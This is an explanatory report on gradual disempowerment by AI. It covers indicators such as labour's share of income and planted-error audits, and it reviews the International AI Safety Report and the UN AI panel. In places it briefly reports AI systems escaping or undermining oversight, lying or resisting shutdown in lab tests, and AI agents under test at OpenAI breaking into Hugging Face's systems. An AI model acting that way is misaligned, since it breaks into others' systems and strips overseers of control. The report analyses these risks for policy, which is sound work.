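Cigarettes offer smokers little they cannot get more safely from other nicotine products. By contrast, AI helps people write, learn, program and detect disease, and some people with disabilities rely on it. A person who uses it all day may be dependent only in the sense that an accountant depends on a spreadsheet. People stopped practising many older skills, such as long division, without losing political power. Campaigners who call ordinary use an addiction would lose credibility with the many people who find AI useful.

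Shame could also make the problem harder to study. Students and employees who expect disapproval would hide how much they use AI, so researchers would underestimate both its benefits and its effects on skill.

Calling AI use a vice also wrongly focuses attention on users. Friedman and colleagues found that cigarette companies talked about choice to shift responsibility from themselves to their customers. A campaign urging people to use less AI could likewise shift responsibility from AI companies to their users. It would also miss most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which depends on how firms and governments use AI to replace people. An employee might use AI because her manager requires it, not out of habit, and she could lose her job if she refused.

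None of this rules out protecting children, or holding companies liable for designs they know cause harm. Both resemble the tobacco rules that restricted sellers but not adult smokers.

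## Could one number track gradual disempowerment?

The most useful numbers for the older problems were published regularly, moved in a clear direction, pointed to a cause and had a threshold or target. Nobody publishes such a number for gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation. Kulveit and colleagues listed possible measures, including labour's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. They also warned that many of these measures have no outside reference point. Acidity has one, since most fish eggs fail to hatch at about pH 5, but nobody knows how many decisions a society can hand over to AI before its people lose control.

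### Labour's share of income

One candidate is already an official statistic. Labour's share is the percentage of a country's income that goes to workers:

labour share = employees' pay and benefits ÷ gross domestic income × 100

Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country, including profits and rents. In the United States, labour's share of this income was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The American economy produces about $33 trillion a year, so each percentage point is about $330 billion a year.

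The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* has annual figures going back to 1929. The table uses these figures through 2020 and the bureau's revised figures of September 2026 for later years.

| Year | Labour's share | Place in the series |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% | Lowest year |
| 1945 | 56.4% | Wartime high |
| 1970 | 58.4% | Highest year |
| 2001 | 56.5% | Start of a five-year fall |
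| 2006 | 53.4% | End of that fall |
| 2008 | 55.3% | Partial recovery |
| 2014 | 52.2% | Lowest since 1941 |
| 2020 | 54.6% | Brief rise in the pandemic |
| 2022 | 51.7% | Below the 2014 low |
| 2025 | 50.9% | Lowest since 1935 |
| 2026, third quarter | 49.6% | Just above the 1929 figure |

Whether the share has left its historical range depends on which years are included. Since 2022 it has been below 52.2 per cent, its lowest figure from 1946 to 2021. It is still above the low for the whole series, 49.5 per cent in 1929, but that year is a poor comparison because far more Americans then worked for themselves on farms or in small shops, and their earnings do not count as employees' pay. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late to explain the 2022 figure.

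A fall over a few years is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The share dropped by 3.1 points between 2001 and 2006 and by another 3.1 between 2008 and 2014, and each time it regained part of the loss within three years. The fall from 2020 to 2025 was only somewhat larger, at 3.7 points. The share also tends to rise in recessions, when profits shrink faster than pay. A cautious analyst would therefore wait to see whether it stays low through a whole business cycle. The last complete American cycle lasted twelve years, from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so a firm answer might not come until the mid-2030s.

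Revisions can also reverse close comparisons. In September 2026 government statisticians lowered the 2024 figure from 51.9 to 51.4 per cent, about as much as the share had recently been falling each year. The final figure for 2026 could therefore be above or below the 1929 figure. International Business Times reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but 1929 was also below half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) more accurately calls 2026 the only year below half since 1929.

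The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure of labour's share every quarter, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. It was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau had earlier announced a record low of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter, but later revisions evidently raised that figure. The share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Kulveit and colleagues, using another dataset, had described labour's share of the American economy as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, but the official series show much more movement.

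Neither series can show that AI caused the recent fall. Phillips points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years. Hyatt (2026), in *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*, lists the decline of unions, the rise of China and technological change as explanations that researchers have offered. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's argument that the recent productivity gains predate AI. AI could also lower the share without replacing any workers, because the profits of companies that sell chips and data-centre space count in the same total. Comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late would give better evidence, but only about pay.

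The number makes headlines. CBS News, Axios and Fortune all reported record lows between June and September 2026. Fifty per cent is also an easy threshold to remember, although workers' influence doesn't change in any special way when the share crosses it.

### What AI companies can count

AI companies can see how people use their products, which is a more direct measure of disempowerment than national income. Anthropic's Economic Index, published several times since February 2025, sorts conversations by work task and by whether the user hands the task over ("automation") or works through it with Claude ("augmentation"). Automation made up 43 per cent of conversations in the first edition, 49 per cent in August 2025 and 45 per cent that November. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share was 77 per cent in August 2025.

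The website *Metrics to Track Human Influence* lists the Index as a resource, but the automation figure is hard to interpret. It is a share of Claude conversations, so it would stay the same if people brought Claude ten times as many tasks in the same proportions. Handing over a task is also often sensible. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on a discussion forum, points out that programmers who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any important kind of power. The post suggests also interviewing users, since most measures of AI adoption cannot distinguish uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them.

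Sharma, McCain and colleagues tried to make that distinction in *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), a study of Claude conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not match their values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project in a forest, an AI model might tell them that the forest is scrubland, press them to put economic growth first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered by this definition.

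Another AI system rated the conversations for their *potential* to cause such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Severe potential for harm was rare, and its most common form was distorted beliefs. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025, but they could not say why. New models came out that month, but the kind of people who sent feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

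Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The new paper links the two ideas by suggesting that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' work reflects human values less well, economic and cultural life could drift away from what people want before AI replaces anyone entirely. This link is plausible, but the study did not test it. Its measure covers single conversations, and a country's chatbot users could all be well informed and still lose influence over their employers and government.

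Anthropic holds the data for both measures and decides when to publish. Keeling's carbon dioxide record became more convincing because NOAA ran its own instruments alongside his. No outside organization has a comparable record of Claude conversations. The results also may not apply to other companies' chatbots.

### Culture and government

Kulveit and colleagues wanted to know how much widely consumed content people still create. Graphite, a search marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of new articles on the web. It also found that people had written most of the articles in Google's search results, so the share of AI-written articles is a poor measure of what people read.

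Decisions in government are more important and harder to count. A ministry can report how many staff use AI, but that number wouldn't distinguish an official who checks its advice carefully from one who approves everything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people are more disempowered if they "rubber-stamp" AI decisions. Auditors could test for this by planting errors in AI recommendations and counting how many the officials catch. If officials caught 80 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 a few years later, human review would have weakened. An agency could also set a minimum acceptable catch rate.

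Such a test would miss some failures. A commenter on the post notes that institutions may spot a mistake and still respond slowly, or not respond because they fear legal liability. Officials who know that auditors plant errors may also check more carefully during the test than usual. Even so, a catch rate would measure human control more directly than any income statistic.

| Candidate | Recent value | Publisher and schedule | Link to lost influence | Possible threshold |
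|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | US government, quarterly | Weak, since pay has many other causes | 50% |
| Labour's share in US nonfarm business | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | US government, quarterly | Weak, for the same reason | None in use |
| Claude conversations that hand over a task | 45%, November 2025 | Anthropic, no fixed schedule | Unclear, since delegation can help people | None |
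| Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Under 0.1%, January 2026 study | Anthropic, single study | Closer, but only for individuals | None |
| New web articles written by AI | About half, 2025 | Graphite, occasional | Weak, since people may not read them | None |
| Planted errors that officials catch | No figure | Nobody | Direct, for the agency tested | A minimum catch rate |

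Labour's share has the best record, so anyone who needed a headline number tomorrow would have to use it and keep explaining its limits. The audit test has the clearest meaning, and starting the audits now would be more useful in the long run because nobody can reconstruct the early years of a series later.

### Proposals for an index

Some researchers hope to combine several measures. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud discussed projects that might help. The published summary lists a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" that would track how much agency people are losing, but gives no values for it. The website *Tracking AI Influence* already gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, along with related news.

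Any combined score hides choices about what matters. Suppose an index rates human influence from 0 to 1, and one country scores 0.9 for the economy, 0.9 for culture and 0.3 for the state. Its average is 0.7, the same as for a country that scores 0.7 on all three. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses in one area spread to others, the first country may be in more danger.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar scale from 0 to 1 as shorthand, and acknowledges that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests to include. The paper also distinguishes how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. Two countries could have the same score today even if only one of them could still reverse course.

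A more mathematical proposal concerns one person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified form, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines the loss as:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − value expected with the AI

Both values are based on the person's original goals, because an adviser who changed what people wanted could otherwise make any outcome look like a success. If someone could have reached 70 alone and can expect 60 after relying on the AI, the index is 10. If they can expect 90 instead, the index is −20, which is a gain. The formula is clear, but outside a model nobody can observe what a person would have achieved alone, especially once nearly everyone uses AI.

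### More income and less influence

Even a well-measured income figure could look healthy for too long. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive half. If the economy then grows tenfold while labour's share falls to 10 per cent, workers' income doubles from 50 units to 100, even though their share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths.

The United States already shows a mild version of this. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0 per cent, but American businesses' output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, and labour's share reached a record low.

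Government payments could widen the gap between people's income and their influence. If AI did most of the work and the state taxed the profits to support everyone, household income might hold up well. But citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes, and household income alone would not show their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can in this way move the problem from the economy into politics.

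Labour's share of income could also stay high while control passes to machines. A bank might keep all its loan officers on full pay while they approve whatever its software recommends.

Duvenaud expects the early period to look good for most people, with cheaper goods and better services. Politicians who consult AI may represent voters better at first. He compares the possible outcome to what happened to Britain's landed aristocracy, which had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and to kings who kept their titles after losing their power. These cases show that people can keep their rank and still lose influence, though ordinary people gained from both changes.

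In some fields, the warning may come too late to be useful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that small losses of human control over military systems might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority. The paper suggests that researchers might detect the trend earlier by following the same systems over time, once they define more clearly what to look for.

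### Is the process itself well enough specified?

An indicator of gradual disempowerment can only be as good as the account of disempowerment behind it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, do not describe the social mechanisms in enough detail. In these scenarios each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but Jedlička objects that they leave out feedback in the other direction, in which people notice what is happening and resist.

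History gives some support to this. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers struck in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička expects larger conflicts between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who lose work or autonomy. The European Union, China and the United States may also diverge because their laws and institutions differ. The paper's term "social singularity" means a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived.

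If Jedlička is right, a single world figure would average countries moving in opposite directions, and extending today's trend would be a poor forecast. Publishing the indicator could also affect what it measures, since a widely reported fall in labour's share might lead workers to organise and push the share back up.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they name mechanisms besides competition between companies. Firms can copy an AI system at little cost, while a human expert needs years of training, and employers face minimum wages and payroll taxes only for people. Workers and firms also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it easier to replace people. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance too, but they expect AI surveillance to help governments stop unrest early, and they think limits on AI will mostly just delay disempowerment unless many countries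 adopt them. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived.

The reply answers the charge that the mechanisms are missing, but it does not estimate how strong they are. Jedlička does not estimate the strength of resistance either, so neither side can yet say whether the mechanisms or the resistance would win.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) shows how far the field is from such estimates. Its model assumes that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, a rate based on studies of outsourcing and of people who rely on AI. After ten years, they would have 43 per cent of their original capacity left. The paper also tests rates from 3 to 15 per cent, which would leave between 74 and 20 per cent. Ten years of planted-error tests in a few government agencies would show whether any of these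 rates is close to the truth.

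## Can scientific panels on AI do what the climate and ozone panels did?

There is no official measure of gradual disempowerment, but two international groups of experts already review the evidence on AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a United Nations panel. Both work much faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and neither needs governments to approve its text. But no treaty backs either group in the way one backed the ozone panels, which owed much of their effect to governments' obligation under that treaty to review their rules after each assessment.

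### How the two bodies work

The safety report began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, has chaired it from the start. About 75 experts contributed to the interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, which came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in autumn 2025. Each edition came out shortly before an international AI summit.

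According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote this second edition, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In total, more than 100 experts took part. The nominees gave technical feedback but had no veto, and the report contains no policy recommendations. The nominating countries include China, India and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

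Governments promised a UN panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to the panel's website. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. It first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July and a thematic brief, a shorter study of one subject, on 21 September.

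| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | IPCC | Ozone panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Member governments, since 1988 | Montreal Protocol |
| Who writes? | Bengio and a team of over 30 | The 40 members, with UN drafting staff | Scientists whom governments and other bodies nominate | Hundreds of international experts |
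| Who approves the text? | The chair and writers | The members, by broad consensus | Governments, line by line for the summaries | The authors and co-chairs |
| How often? | About once a year, with short updates | Yearly, with briefs in between | Every five to eight years | At least every four years |
| Who pays? | The British government and Mila, a Canadian research institute, provide the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Governments, voluntarily | A treaty fund covers the secretariat and some experts' travel |
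| Must anyone respond? | No | No, but the panel presents its report to a UN meeting | No | Governments must review their controls |

The UN panel is the closer of the two to the ozone model, because governments meet to hear its findings at a Global Dialogue on AI. However, those governments have no agreed limits on AI that they could tighten in response.

### What the safety report covers

Neither body has written a section on gradual disempowerment. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues has about 51 pages on risks, and its contents page shows how they are divided.

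| Risk | Pages |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons | 26 |
| Unreliable AI systems | 5 |
| Loss of control | 8 |
| Labour market impacts | 5 |
| Risks to human autonomy | 7 |

Labour and autonomy get 12 pages, nearly a quarter of the space, but most of those pages are about individual workers and users. Bengio and colleagues call the early evidence on labour mixed. AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment, while other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one freelance platform, writers' monthly earnings were down 5.2 per cent four months after ChatGPT's release. Economists' expectations differ largely because they disagree about whether AI will eventually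 do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

The labour section also covers the risk that income will shift from workers to the owners of capital. It treats this as a question of inequality and does not address whether people would lose political influence once employers no longer needed them.

The autonomy section covers people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. In one experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another, people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested. A study of 666 people linked heavy use of AI tools to lower self-rated critical thinking, though people who already think less critically may use AI more.

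Bengio and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but they report that doctors' ability to find tumours without AI fell by about 6 per cent. The detection rate actually fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth.

Bengio and colleagues discuss gradual loss of influence mainly in two places. A footnote to the loss-of-control section defines "passive" loss of control, in which society relies on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that people lose control. The section itself covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems escape or undermine human oversight. Later, in the autonomy section, they raise the possibility of harm to individuals accumulating across the economy, politics and society until it crosses some threshold. They call this "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure it.

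The evidence is weak, but that does not fully explain why gradual disempowerment got so little space. Active loss of control got eight pages, though the evidence for it at the time also came mostly from laboratory experiments and theory. The writing group knew about gradual disempowerment, since it included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. One likely reason for the difference is that researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI model lies or resists shutdown, but cannot run a similar test on a whole economy.

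### What the UN panel covers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives economics less than two pages but asks more directly who will benefit from AI and what will happen to labour. It calls the distribution of the gains "the unresolved core question". In one scenario it cites, automating nearly all work raises output about tenfold, while labour's share of income falls from around 60 per cent towards zero. The panel also warns that countries that rely on labour taxes could face fiscal trouble. It treats this shift as a budget problem, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments have less need to listen to people who no longer pay for them.

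The panel's main concerns about dependence are people who grow attached to AI companions and countries that rely on foreign AI. Such countries may gain access to the technology but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. They would be losing influence to foreign companies and governments rather than to AI systems. The panel also thinks the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could weaken democratic accountability.

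The panel comes closest to discussing gradual disempowerment in its list of evidence gaps. It says that it is poorly understood how individual use of AI comes to affect society, and that existing studies offer snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory".

The panel's first thematic brief was about sudden danger. It responded to an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Gradual disempowerment could advance far without meeting this definition, because every system might still obey its user.

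News coverage had a similar emphasis. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story about the July report under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), although the panel had also covered jobs, languages, schools and farming.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups warn governments of an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may act after the damage has happened.

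The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, the time a careful study might take from design to publication, that means growth of between

2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times and 2^(24/4) = 64 times

The study would therefore describe AI systems far weaker than those in use when it came out. Official assessments also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. By September, Bengio said that the three conditions for it had occurred together in a real system.

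Gradual disempowerment makes the dilemma harder because its effects may appear long after the decisions that cause them. A lasting fall in labour's share of income might not be clear until the mid-2030s. By then, companies could have reorganised around AI, and fewer people would have the skills to take the work back.

Ozone negotiators faced a similar choice in 1987 and agreed on modest limits that they could change as evidence arrived. This reduced the harm from a mistake in either direction and gave the expert panels specific limits to advise on. Governments have no agreed first step on gradual disempowerment. The easiest may be to require measurement, for example by testing whether officials catch errors planted in AI recommendations. Such measurement would be useful even if the disempowerment hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

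### Speed and accuracy

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a tradeoff between speed and scientific review. An assessment cycle takes six or seven years at the IPCC, the climate panel, and about three at IPBES, the biodiversity panel, partly because experts review the drafts extensively. The UN AI panel has to report every year, and its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

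The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online, and the report shows signs of haste. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. The economics section puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, applies it only to the United States and counts from 1940. A sentence about the benefits of AI tools in schools cites a 2017 study of a programme that gave children laptops. These slips do not affect the main findings, but one wrong sentence can cause a lot of trouble, as the IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers showed.

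The panel calls the report preliminary and promises wider consultation and regular revision. It has good reason to work quickly, since a six-year-old assessment of AI would now predate ChatGPT. Speed matters less for tracking gradual disempowerment, because one year's change in statistics such as labour's share is not very informative. A thorough review every two or three years would probably be more useful than a hurried one every summer.

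### Independence from governments and companies

Oweke's larger concern is political balance. Governments have a formal role in the IPCC's work, which makes its findings harder for them to disown. During the negotiations over the UN AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would set its own rules.

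Oweke also doubts whether the panel can stay independent of the industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments were also wary of influence from inside the UN. They did not want its digital technology office to run the secretariat, but that office now coordinates it.

The panel answers that its members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. UN staff who helped draft the report answered to the members on its content, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. This independence would make it much harder for a few governments to hold up the AI panel as they have the IPCC, which they have kept without a timetable since 2024. But no government has accepted the panel's conclusions, so any government can ignore an inconvenient one without contradicting itself.

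### Does the definition of AI hide the people behind it?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the UN panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD defined it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped those words in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 did not restore them, but it described AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks that this wording makes AI appear to have no maker and that governments may copy the omission into their policies.

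The rest of the panel's report weakens this criticism because it identifies who builds AI. Salvaggio acknowledges that the panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The panel also reports that private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

Legislators tend to borrow definitions from scientific assessments, and few will read a whole report. The wording would matter especially for gradual disempowerment, which depends on managers and ministers choosing to replace people. If an assessment described AI as taking over jobs and decisions by itself, readers could easily forget that somebody had approved each step.

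### Two reports with many of the same people

Bengio leads both bodies, and two UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report several times, including for the evidence dilemma. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. If they disagree, opponents of regulation could quote one against the other, as they did with the six competing ozone assessments of the early 1980s.

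Bengio and colleagues have tried to divide the work. For 2026 they narrowed the safety report to emerging risks from the most advanced AI, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel. This reduces duplication, but gradual disempowerment falls partly within the scope of both the report and the panel. It depends on advanced AI, the safety report's subject, but it would happen through wages, taxes and institutions, which are among the broader social effects that the UN panel covers.

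### Influence on governments so far

Governments have given both bodies a regular audience. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 safety report, and India planned to showcase it at its AI summit that February. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report to inform the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and its next report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. UN News (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" at the July launch.

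All this is evidence of access, which is easier to get than a change in policy. The ozone panels have a stronger record because in 1992, a year after they reported new losses, governments brought forward the end of CFC production. With AI, the effect of a report will be hard to separate from the effects of incidents, lobbying and elections. It is also early to judge. The UN panel published its first report only in July 2026, and Congress did not require warnings on cigarette packets until a year after the first Surgeon General's report on smoking.

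### What a standing chapter would need

Either report could give gradual disempowerment a regular place by adding a permanent chapter on structural risk, meaning harm from how AI changes institutions rather than from any one system's failure. The chapter's writers would first have to decide what counts as influence, because a person can lose a job, a skill or a say in government without losing the other two.

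They would then need a small set of measures, repeated in the same form in every edition. One could be labour's share of income, which is already available. Another could be the results of "reliance drills", mentioned by Bengio and colleagues, in which organisations test whether staff depend too heavily on AI. The UN panel warns that AI's economic and social effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and AI developers share more data. A chapter could report each year which developers had shared more.

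An AI panel would also have to separate what its members know from what they fear. The IPCC defines its terms for probability, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent. A chapter on structural risk could report high confidence that labour's share of income had fallen, low confidence that AI was the cause, and no estimate yet of the effect on political influence. It should also cover signs of resistance and recovery, or critics such as Jedlička could fairly call it one-sided. Economists, political scientists and historians would have to do much of the writing, because the main uncertainties concern institutions more than software.

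A thematic brief would be a sensible trial. The UN panel's suggested subjects for future briefs include the environment, child safety, courts and financial markets, but not labour or the gradual loss of human influence. The list is open, so the panel could add either.

But the UN panel could not cover the whole subject, because its resolution excludes military uses of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to become less responsive partly because governments would no longer need their citizens as soldiers. The safety report's mandate has no such exclusion, so the report is better suited to cover that part of the question.

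## What events, campaigners and meetings could keep gradual disempowerment in view?

Scientific reports on AI reach ministers and specialists, but few voters read them. Wider attention depends more on events, campaigners and meetings. AI already has many of each, though most concern more immediate harms than a gradual loss of human influence.

### How much attention does AI get?

In September 2026, 1 per cent of Americans named computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The same share named the environment, including climate change, while 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent named inflation. Technology had reached 1 per cent only once between January and July (Gallup, 2026). Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but only 1 per cent gave that answer in July.

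Senior congressional staff had a similar impression of voters. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6 per cent of them named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most in the November 2026 congressional midterms, while 93 per cent named the cost of living.

Other questions produce very different answers. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on what the government's priorities for AI should be. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares surveys of voters from around election day, and *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan on another survey.

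| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? (September) | 1% said computers or technology |
| Which one issue should candidates discuss? (July) | AI did not reach the 4% needed for a place on the published list |
| What drove your vote? (Buchanan, after the election) | 1% said AI, the lowest of the options |
| Which issue mattered most to your vote? (TrueDot, October) | 3% said data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
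| How much did AI and data centres matter to your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |
| How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? (September) | About 80% said extremely or very important |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on answers like the fifth. But in the same NBC poll, about 90 per cent gave government corruption and the cost of living the same weight. The polling firm TrueDot showed how much the wording of a question matters. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but that doesn't explain the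 gap between the two halves.

AI therefore resembles climate change, with widespread concern and few people who put it first.

### What were voters worried about?

Voters were much clearer about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. Lundry counted 47 local ballot measures on them, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, typically with about 77 per cent of the vote. Mills counted 40 wins out of 41. In both counts, the only loss was in the same North Dakota town. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

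Much of this was about money. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23 per cent chose higher electricity bills and 15 per cent chose harm from AI. Separately, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27 per cent. Candidates of both parties also campaigned on children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale.

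A government could retrain workers, keep chatbots away from children and make AI companies pay for their own power stations without addressing gradual disempowerment, because employers and ministries could still go on replacing people with AI.

Many of the 80 per cent who want human control were probably thinking of powerful models that could evade control and hurt humanity, which is how *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the growing concern. Gradual disempowerment could happen without any loss of control of that kind, because an AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could still take away everyone else's bargaining power.

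Two smaller findings are better evidence of concern about influence. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told Mills's panel that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". In TrueDot's survey, 28 per cent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, against 23 per cent who cited the data centres themselves. But Mamo was giving an impression, and Americans complained about politicians long before AI. The American National Election Studies, a university survey, has asked since the 1950s whether people feel they have a say in what the government does. Pollsters could ask the same about employers and AI, which would at least measure concern about influence directly.

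### Does a sudden shock help a gradual problem?

AI had a clear focusing event in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and the UN panel on AI made it the subject of its first brief. California then sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

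Birkland found that such events mostly help people who already have a proposal ready. In this case, those people wanted outside audits, incident reporting and better isolation of AI systems during testing. All three are sensible, but they address AI systems that disobey rather than gradual disempowerment.

The incident may also have displaced slower concerns. A panel can write only a few briefs a year, and the incident took the first place. Antibiotic resistance lost attention in a similar way after 11 September 2001, as did Germany's dying forests after Chernobyl. The American drought of 1988 instead drew attention to a slow problem, because scientists could connect it to the gradual warming they were already describing. A break-in by AI agents has no comparable connection to workers' falling share of income. Advocates could more honestly ask how many people were watching the agents and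 whether those people could intervene, since both problems involve thin supervision.

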